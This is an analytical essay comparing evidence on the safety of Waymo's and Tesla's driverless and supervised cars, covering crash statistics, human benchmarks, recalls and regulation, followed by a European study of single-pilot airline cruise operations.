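Waymo's safety case is meant to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". The company's engineers divide hazards into groups, set acceptance criteria for each group, and check every new combination of software and hardware against those criteria before release. The checks cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and Waymo's operations.

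Waymo's cars have a backup computer and backup steering, braking and power, because a passenger in the back seat cannot take over when a part breaks.

To test driving behaviour, Waymo compares its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver who is already looking at the hazard. That is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. The company's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with the software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This test includes only situations that human drivers got into, so it cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make.

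When a Waymo car meets something its software cannot interpret, it can request remote assistance from an employee, who supplies information about the scene. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) specified that no human controls the car, "either in the vehicle or remotely". The car is still unsupervised, because the remote employee does not have to notice an error and correct it within a second or two. The employee takes over some of the driver's other work, such as deciding how to get past an unusual obstruction, which makes the car less likely to stop in the road.

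Like a Level 3 alert, remote assistance works only if the software detects that it needs help. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it won't request help.

California's newest rules combine all these kinds of evidence. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that companies must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and must submit a structured safety case. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash can only rule out crash rates above about 18 times American drivers' rate of reported crashes. The test miles can reveal a car that is plainly unready, but most of the assurance has to come from the safety case.

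### The record since the drivers left

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes on ordinary streets with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts are approximate and were calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
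|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 |

Waymo therefore had 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than its benchmark and 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

The best outside check is a study by IIHS, which American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government. These include scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

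Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin.

The Austin result probably means very little, because Waymo had driven only 14,000 driverless miles there by June 2024, according to The Verge. Human drivers overall average about one reportable crash per 250,000 miles, so one crash more or fewer could decide the comparison. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and counted 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark there.

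Many of the remaining crashes would be hard for a better machine to prevent. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. But they were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% below the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

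Companies do not have to report how many miles they drive with a safety driver, so outsiders cannot compare how the same car performs with and without one, or estimate how many errors the safety drivers used to catch.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the areas where the company operates, excluding freeways. They divide that count by the miles people drive on the same kinds of road.

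The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because Waymo's own rate describes a single fleet. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. For the whole United States in 2022, counting vehicles instead of crashes raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

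The researchers then adjust for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have ten crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, they average 3.6. If they did four-fifths of it there, as a taxi fleet might, they would average 8.4. The adjustment is reasonable, but it can more than double the human benchmark, so the result depends heavily on getting it right.

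This may partly explain why IIHS found only a 35% reduction in crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes there. IIHS took its human mileage from regional data. It also counted different kinds of crash over an earlier period, so the two figures would differ anyway.

Finally, Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, which if anything makes them harder for Waymo to beat.

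Critics have several other objections:

- The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare its cars with attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles attentive people drive.
- Human drivers have older cars on average. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes on its data hub, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.
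- The benchmark takes no account of the time of day, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. Analysts whom Quartz (2026) cites also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.
- Some harm involves no crash. The Verge describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such events rarely appear in the federal data.

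The last objection is the most serious, because no adjustment to the benchmark would fix it. The others concern the size of the 82% reduction in injury crashes. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel that reduction, and nothing in the criticism suggests an error that large.

### Why injuries came years before deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. The next table applies the rule of three to each kind of crash. Its last row uses Kalra and Paddock's national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads.

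| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Shortest clean record that could match it | When Waymo's driverless total passed that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million miles | By late 2023 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million miles | By late 2023 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million miles | By mid-2024 |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million miles | About July 2026 |

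The early injury evidence was strong. The Verge (2023) reported that Waymo's cars had been in three injury crashes in just over 7 million miles. At the human benchmark used then, 2.78 per million miles, human drivers would have had about 20. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate, the chance of three or fewer injury crashes would have been about four in a million.

Human drivers would be expected to be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. Waymo's data contain three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. If none was fatal, the data rule out a death rate above 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. If one was fatal, that upper limit rises to 1.7, and if all three were, it rises to 2.9.

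If the cars' death rate were actually 80% below the human rate, they would have only a 55% chance of driving 271 million miles without a fatal crash. Even one fatal crash in that distance would be too many to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was below the human one. After about 580 million miles, two would still be few enough to show it, and the cars would have an 87% chance of having two or fewer. The fleet drove about 50 million miles in three months in the spring of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

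Until then, Waymo's effect on deaths has to be inferred from serious injuries. That inference holds only on the roads where Waymo collected the data, which do not include freeways, where crashes happen at much higher speeds.

### Carrying evidence to a new city or a new program

The 271 million miles come from more than one place and many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo adds the versions together because splitting the total would leave too few miles for each. If it released a new version every month while driving 4 million miles a week, each version would drive about 17 million miles. That is just enough to compare serious injuries, but a small fraction of what is needed to compare deaths.

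New cities have the same problem. Waymo's data show no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction compared with human drivers, but the cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

The cars' record in Phoenix should count as evidence when they drive in new conditions, but not in full. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference to give such evidence partial credit. In its example, a car drives in one city with the same software, first in winter and then in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios in either season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because dangerous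 conditions make up 9% of scenarios in summer and 14% in winter. The aim is to show that the car fails at most once in 1,000 summer scenarios.

With 200 summer scenarios and no failures, the assessor can be 84% confident of this. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises that to 90%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the assessor's one-in-ten doubt that summer is no worse than winter.

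The exact exchange rate depends on the assumed numbers, so it does not apply directly to Waymo. The example is also an easy case, because the streets and software stay the same and the new season is probably safer. A company moving from Phoenix to San Francisco could hardly claim that its new streets were at least as safe, because human drivers there have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work.

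The old evidence must also be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can override a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by braking for nothing or by not braking for a real hazard. If the log records four failures without their type, an assessor cannot tell how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can become overconfident in the software. They suggest recording the software version and driving conditions with every decision, at least where practical.

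Expanding in stages limits the damage if evidence from earlier driving turns out to be misleading. Waymo enters a new city with trials on a closed course, followed by phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a failure has a 50% chance of driving another 10 million without one, and a 91% chance of driving another one million. The formula assumes that conditions stay the same, so a company entering a new city should take an even smaller step.

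### Faults that took a large fleet to find

A fault that appears on average once in 10 million miles had an even chance of never appearing in the 7 million driverless miles that Waymo had driven by late 2023. At 4 million miles a week, it would appear about every two and a half weeks.

Waymo's recalls are a partial record of such faults. In these recalls, the company usually updates the software rather than taking back the cars. The table draws on filings with the regulator NHTSA, including NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), *24E-049* (2024) and *25E-034* (2025). It also draws on NHTSA's letters about the May and June 2026 recalls and on Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The November figures come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

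| Recall | Vehicles | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Collisions with a towed vehicle |
| June 2024 | 672 | Collision with a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Low-speed collisions with gates and chains |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into standing water on faster roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed through closed freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes; failing to stay stopped for police hand signals |

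Another recall, in December 2025, concerned the cars' behaviour around stopped school buses. A human supervisor would have handled most of these situations, including flooded roads, without special training.

The freeway fault also shows how errors can cluster when every car runs the same program. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes a recall notice that lists one failure to recognise a closure on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but when one Waymo car fails to recognise a closure, the next is likely to fail too. However, one successful repair fixes the whole fleet.

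Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 because of construction zones. From 16 June it installed software to detect and avoid the closed areas, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and it later resumed the rides. The software did not work well enough. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

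California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. The company said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. The incident would therefore add nothing to the crash statistics, which could not measure the danger the regulator acted on.

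Before it lifts the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo had no final fix by late November. Its taxis still drive themselves on city streets, but on freeways it is testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

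## Tesla: from supervised driving to robotaxis without monitors

Tesla sells its supervised system to the public, so its customers do the supervising that Waymo paid its own employees to do. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and follows a route on most roads, but it is Level 2 because the owner must stay ready to take over. Tesla trains its software on data from these drives and plans to remove the supervisor once the software is good enough.

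By July 2026, customers had driven 12 billion miles using Tesla's system under their own supervision, according to *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a blog post by Basenor, which sells car accessories. That is more than 40 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. Supervised miles can't show that a car is safe on its own, because if they could, Tesla would have had enough of them years ago.

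### Ten years of forecasts

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has promised unsupervised driving since late 2016, when the company released a video suggesting that its software needed only fine-tuning. Fortune (2024) reports that a lead engineer later told a court that Tesla had doctored the video at Musk's request. The table compares some of Musk's forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast made | What Musk expected | What happened |
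|---|---|---|
| October 2016, press call | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip in 2017 |
| April 2019, investor event | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025 |
| January 2022, earnings call | Self-driving safer than a human within the year | Owners still had to supervise |
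| October 2024, product launch | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in Texas and California in 2025 | Owners still had to supervise |
| December 2025 | Robotaxis without monitors in Austin by the end of the month | The first ran on 22 January 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in late 2026 at the earliest | Tesla was still selling the supervised version in October |

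The December 2025 forecast comes from a reader's recollection in a comment on Electrek, and the last one comes from Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles*. The long-range forecasts missed by years, while the one about a few cars in one city missed by three weeks. This pattern fits the thesis that the last step is much larger than it looks while humans are still supervising, but the support is weak because a chief executive who is selling cars has other reasons to be optimistic.

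According to TeslaMagz, Musk said for years that the software would need about 6 billion miles to win broad regulatory approval. In January 2026, he wrote that safe unsupervised driving takes "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training* (2026) points out that he was explaining why Nvidia, a new competitor, was years behind. Tesla had already removed the monitors from some Austin robotaxis when its customers passed 10 billion miles that spring, and it still did not let those customers stop watching afterwards.

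The figure of 10 billion miles happens to be close to the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. But they meant miles driven without human supervision.

### Removing the monitors

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). A safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat of each car and could reach only some of the controls. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began running cars with no monitor aboard. It first moved the monitors into cars that followed the robotaxis, and later relied on occasional remote control, according to Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026).

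The driverless fleet grew slowly until the summer. In late July, Tesla reported 380,000 miles without a monitor. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by 20 August. On 3 September, Tesla announced one million unsupervised miles at an event for the Cybercab, its two-door robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. At the time, it was running cars without monitors in six cities in Texas and Florida, but *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) notes that California still required a monitor in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area.

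On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the total included supervised driving. The fleet's reported total in mid-October was 3.1 million miles, so reaching 10 million driverless miles would have required more than a million miles a week from then on. The fleet's best week until then was 558,000 miles, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. A fast-growing fleet could have driven that many miles, but the total may well include miles with a monitor.

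Tesla began running cars without monitors seven months after its first robotaxi rides, and had removed the monitors from all its Austin cars after about 14 months. Waymo took almost three years to get from its first car with an empty driver's seat to a public service. Tesla had the advantage of better AI, and Kothari notes that Texas and Florida restrict autonomous vehicles less than other states do. Tesla also saved time by gathering less evidence first, since nobody insisted on seeing it. Its robotaxis had driven an estimated 800,000 miles by February 2026, whereas Waymo's cars had driven over 20 million before the public could ride without a safety driver.

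Tesla employees still sometimes drive its robotaxis remotely. The newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found five crashes in federal records in which a remote employee was driving, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the employee took control. The job is therefore closer to Waymo's remote assistance than to supervision, although Tesla's employee steers and brakes instead of giving advice. Motorhead found no similar crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

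### What billions of supervised miles measure

Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion supervised miles in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one every 660,000 miles. The supervised rate reflects the machine and the driver together, and no number of supervised miles can separate how often the machine makes errors from how often the driver fails to catch them.

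The table shows what the same record would imply about the machine alone for different miss rates.

| Dangerous errors that drivers miss | Miles per major collision without a driver | Compared with Tesla's figure for the average driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.7 million | 4 times safer |
| 1 in 8 | 660,000 | The same |
| 1 in 100 | 53,000 | 12 times more dangerous |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,300 | 125 times more dangerous |

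The calculation is rough, because some of the 830 collisions were probably other drivers' fault and would not become more common without the supervisor. But the range is so wide that the record fits both a car that is ready to drive alone and one that is nowhere near ready. Another 10 billion miles would make the 5.3 million figure more precise but would not narrow the range.

Tesla makes much the same point in *Article 39*, a filing that seeks European regulators' approval for the supervised system. It argues that the system's safety is "not contingent on flawless performance" and depends partly on the driver's ability to take over. As evidence that drivers pay attention, it reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after a distraction warning. This is reassuring about the supervised car, but attentive drivers catch more errors, so a worse system could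 have the same collision record if its drivers were more attentive.

The filing's tests have the same limitation. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 supervised miles in Europe without a collision that the company attributed to the system. The system also passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, and Tesla counted none of the roughly 77 failures as safety-critical. A driver can put up with a car that gets one roundabout in 90 wrong, but without the driver, somebody would have to show that all those failures were harmless.

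### Crashes that did not happen

Counting interventions seems to avoid this problem, because drivers intervene only when they think the machine is wrong. In 2024, Fortune cited a crowdsourced site where Tesla owners reported having to intervene about every 125 miles.

But drivers take over for many reasons. The car may be about to hit somebody, or it may be hesitating at a junction while the driver behind honks. Without a driver, the 2024 software would have crashed every 1,250 miles if one intervention in ten prevented a crash, or every 1.25 million miles if one in 10,000 did. The share of interventions that prevented a crash is a conjecture, because nobody saw what would have happened without them. An engineer can replay the scene in a simulator, but the result depends on how the simulated car and the people around it behave after the takeover.

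Counting interventions also misses errors the driver never noticed. Most of these do no harm because the road happens to be clear, but a robotaxi would also make them when something is in the way.

### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

Independent analysts also dispute Tesla's figures for supervised driving. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, examined the company's November 2025 report, which advertised seven times fewer major collisions than the average driver has. He objects that the average American car is over 12 years old and lacks safety features that every new car has. For highways, the report gave 8.9 million miles per major collision with the system on, 5 million for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and 1.5 million for the average car. Teslas using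 the system therefore went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average car, but only 1.8 times as far as similar Teslas driven by hand.

Several of Koopman's other objections concern how Tesla counts:

- Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if it was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- The most violent crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them.
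- The figures for human drivers include cars that were towed away with no airbag deployed, while Tesla leaves such crashes out of its own count.
- Drivers may use the system on easier stretches and take over in conditions such as sun glare, so the hard miles count as manual ones.

Tesla acknowledges that its estimate for the average American driver involves unavoidable assumptions, and argues that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct. That comparison shows 40% to 69% fewer major collisions when the system is on, depending on the road type, with the smallest reduction on local streets. But Tesla states in the European filing that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which affect when people switch the system on.

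Koopman concludes that the report supports no useful conclusion either way. He is right about the sevenfold claim. A roughly twofold difference between similar cars is harder to dismiss, though differences between easy and hard miles could plausibly produce it. Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the driver remains fully responsible. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now sells the system there as "Tesla Assisted Driving".

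### The record without monitors

Only the driverless miles are direct evidence of how the system performs without a supervisor. By the rule of three, if a given kind of failure doesn't occur in a million miles, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below three per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a million miles without an injury crash would be just enough to show that the system has no more of them than human drivers do. That record would still be consistent with a serious-injury rate as high as 14 times the human rate and a death rate as high as 275 times.

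Tesla based its strongest claim on much less evidence. In July, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the first 380,000 unsupervised miles had produced "zero notable incidents", as Compton reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026). The website Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of the same result. The calculation is correct if "notable" means an injury crash and human drivers have 2.78 of those per million miles. Tesla had reported at least six driverless crashes to the federal regulator for May and June alone. Some were plainly not the car's fault, including two that EVwire describes, in which other drivers hit a stationary Tesla.

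The next table uses Motorhead's count of the federal reports for the driverless cars. The monitored mileage is an outside estimate, which Fortune (2026) and others cite.

| Tesla's robotaxis | Miles | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Austin, almost entirely with monitors, to early 2026 | About 800,000 | 14 | 18 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | 24 | 12 |

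Crashes did not become much more frequent when the monitors left, as they should have if the system had stayed the same and the monitors had been catching most of its errors. The crash rate appeared to fall, but there were so few crashes that this could easily be chance. The software may have improved, or Tesla may have chosen easier routes. The monitors may also have prevented few of these crashes, since someone in the passenger seat with limited controls can do little about a scrape at walking pace. The harm-rate model predicts that such a weak supervisor is easy to replace.

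Comparing these rates with those of human drivers is harder because the federal reports include minor scrapes, which is why IIHS kept only 22% of the crashes it reviewed. Electrek put the monitored fleet's crash rate at about four times the human average. If the share IIHS kept also applied to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, about five would remain, or 2.6 per million miles, which is below the 4.06 that IIHS found for human drivers where Waymo operates. But with only five crashes, the true rate could be from 0.8 to 5.8, so the data cannot show whether the cars crash more or less often than people.

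Tesla long withheld descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could not sort them by cause. Electrek (2026) could report that robotaxis had hit a bus, a heavy truck and a pole at low speed, but not why. The descriptions have since become public, but headline counts can still mislead. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of them happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver.

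The best evidence for Tesla is its first robotaxi safety report, from October. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, gives its main figures. In 3.1 million miles, the cars injured nobody and deployed no airbags, whereas Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four crashes with airbag deployments. Federal records contain at least one possible exception. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September entry in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care.

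Even counting the pothole incident, cars that were only as safe as human drivers would have had about a one in 800 chance of so few injury crashes. This estimate depends on Tesla's own benchmark and on complete reporting, and the places the brief covers include California, where the cars carry monitors. If the figures hold up, three million miles with few or no people watching are better evidence about injuries than 12 billion supervised miles. They provide almost no evidence about deaths, because driving that far without a death is consistent with a death rate about 90 times the human one.

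### What a large fleet is good for

Supervised miles are much more useful for improving a car than for proving it safe. Tesla's customers drive about 29 million supervised miles a day, according to Carscoops, while Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the spring of 2026. A situation that arises once in a billion miles would occur about every five weeks in Tesla's fleet and every five years in Waymo's.

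*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) explains how a company can use such data. The company first trains a neural network to imitate good human driving, which works well in ordinary traffic but poorly in rare situations. It then collects those situations from the fleet, adds simulated ones, and rewards the network for handling them safely. A driver's intervention is useful even if it prevented nothing, because it marks a moment worth examining. The approach still depends on somebody or something flagging the moment, so the network can't learn from an error that neither the driver nor the software notices.

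Waymo disagrees with Tesla's approach of growing a driver-assistance system into a driverless one. Lambert reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) that Waymo calls this a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top until the climber reaches it. Tesla's record fits that description up to 2025. Its driverless taxis since then show that the approach can produce a driverless service, though Waymo still drives about seven times as many driverless miles a week.

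Tesla could also deploy a proven system faster than Waymo could. Its cars rely on cameras and lack the laser sensors Waymo uses, and Nebot and Berrio Perez put the hardware cost of a Waymo car at about ten times that of a comparable Tesla. Millions of customers already own cars that Tesla can update remotely.

Not all of those cars could take the update. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk told shareholders in December that the computer chip in roughly 4 million older Teslas has a flaw that leaves it with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth, instead of the planned third. Those cars may need new hardware or a smaller version of the software, which would need separate safety evidence. Tesla has said that private buyers may receive their first Cybercabs by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*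 that those buyers will not be able to use the cars. The Cybercab has no controls for a supervisor, and Tesla does not yet let customers' cars drive unsupervised.

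## One pilot instead of two: the European study of 2022 to 2025

Waymo and Tesla removed the only person watching the car, whereas aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one of an airliner's two pilots sleep during the cruise. The other would still supervise the autopilot, so the level of automation would hardly change on most scales. But a European study that ended in 2025 could not show that having one pilot on duty during the cruise would be as safe as having two.

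The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), with the German Aerospace Centre and the consultancy Deep Blue. EASA distinguishes two concepts. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other rests. In "single-pilot operations", which might follow, one pilot handles the whole flight.

### What the industry hoped to save

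Long flights often carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns resting. If one pilot could fly the cruise alone, two pilots could cover some of these routes. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, give this as the purpose of the solo cruise, but they found no clear saving in their cost analysis. European rules also limit how long a crew may be on duty, and Zon and Roelen saw no sign that regulators would raise those limits. Unless the limits rise, airlines would pay for new cockpit systems and training and get little back.

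According to EASA's summary, European rules for commercial flights require two pilots at the controls of every jet and of any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The one existing exception is a procedure called controlled rest, which lets a tired pilot nap briefly in the cockpit while the other flies.

| | Controlled rest today | Proposed solo cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Time for sleep | Up to 45 minutes | Up to 130 minutes in one experiment |
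| Recovery after waking | 20 minutes | 15 or 20 minutes in the experiments |
| Time the other pilot flies alone | About 65 minutes | 120 to 150 minutes |
| Place of rest | Pilot's seat | Cockpit or a separate rest area |

Pilots already fly alone while a colleague sleeps, as the manufacturers can fairly point out, but their proposal would roughly double the time alone and make it a planned part of the flight. The extra time also makes toilet breaks a problem, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average and the lone pilot has to stay strapped in. Zon and Roelen would count a pilot who cannot wait as incapacitated, and the only replacement may have just woken up.

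### How the researchers tested it

The researchers listed situations a crew may face, from a routine call to air traffic control to an engine failure, and described how two pilots handle each one. They then went through the list again with one pilot asleep and considered what would have to take over that pilot's work.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure shows how the method works. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The researchers assumed that the aircraft would start an emergency descent by itself, but the resting pilot would still have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within about 15 seconds. Zon and Roelen could not tell whether that was feasible.

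The team also surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator, and *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the one in an A350 simulator.

| | A320 experiment | A350 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 crews (10 pilots) | 9 crews (18 pilots) |
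| Main subject | Sleep, fatigue, boredom and performance after waking | Workload and decisions |
| Resting pilot | Slept in the cockpit | Stayed awake outside the simulator |
| Emergencies | Airport closure, then an engine fire | Passenger's illness; failure of two hydraulic systems |

Both samples were small. The A320 team struggled to recruit the ten crews it wanted for two visits each. Even if all nine A350 crews had flown perfectly, the result would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%. The experiments could therefore reveal problems but not prove that a solo cruise was safe enough.

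### Waking a pilot in an emergency

People are groggy after waking, a state known as sleep inertia, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. In the A320 experiment, three crews had to end the rest early because their destination airport closed. An engine fire followed three minutes later. The other two crews had the same fire 40 minutes after a full rest period ended.

The woken pilots had been awake for only about four minutes when the fire began, but their crews were almost as fast as the rested crews. They pressed the fire button after 1.0 minutes on average, compared with 0.9, and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. However, one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs.

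This test was easier than many real emergencies would be. The airport closure had woken the resting pilots before the fire started, and the two with usable sleep recordings had woken from light sleep. A fire that began while the resting pilot was in deep sleep could have gone worse.

The A350 experiment tested a rule meant to protect against grogginess. A returning pilot could watch and be briefed, but had to wait 15 minutes before touching the controls or helping to make decisions. When the emergency was a sick passenger, the returning pilot broke the rule in five of the nine crews. Two of those pilots were fully back at work within about three minutes of the call.

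These pilots had not been asleep, so they had little reason to wait. But groggy pilots tend to overestimate how fit they are, and they would be under more pressure in a real emergency. Zon and Roelen expect many pilots to ignore a fixed waiting time, and participants thought the wait especially unrealistic when the returning pilot was the captain. A safety case should not depend on pilots following this rule.

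### Staying awake alone

Four of the five pilots who flew alone in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The two who completed the full segment rated their boredom at six out of seven. As with the Uber operator, long periods of watching a reliable machine made it hard to stay alert.

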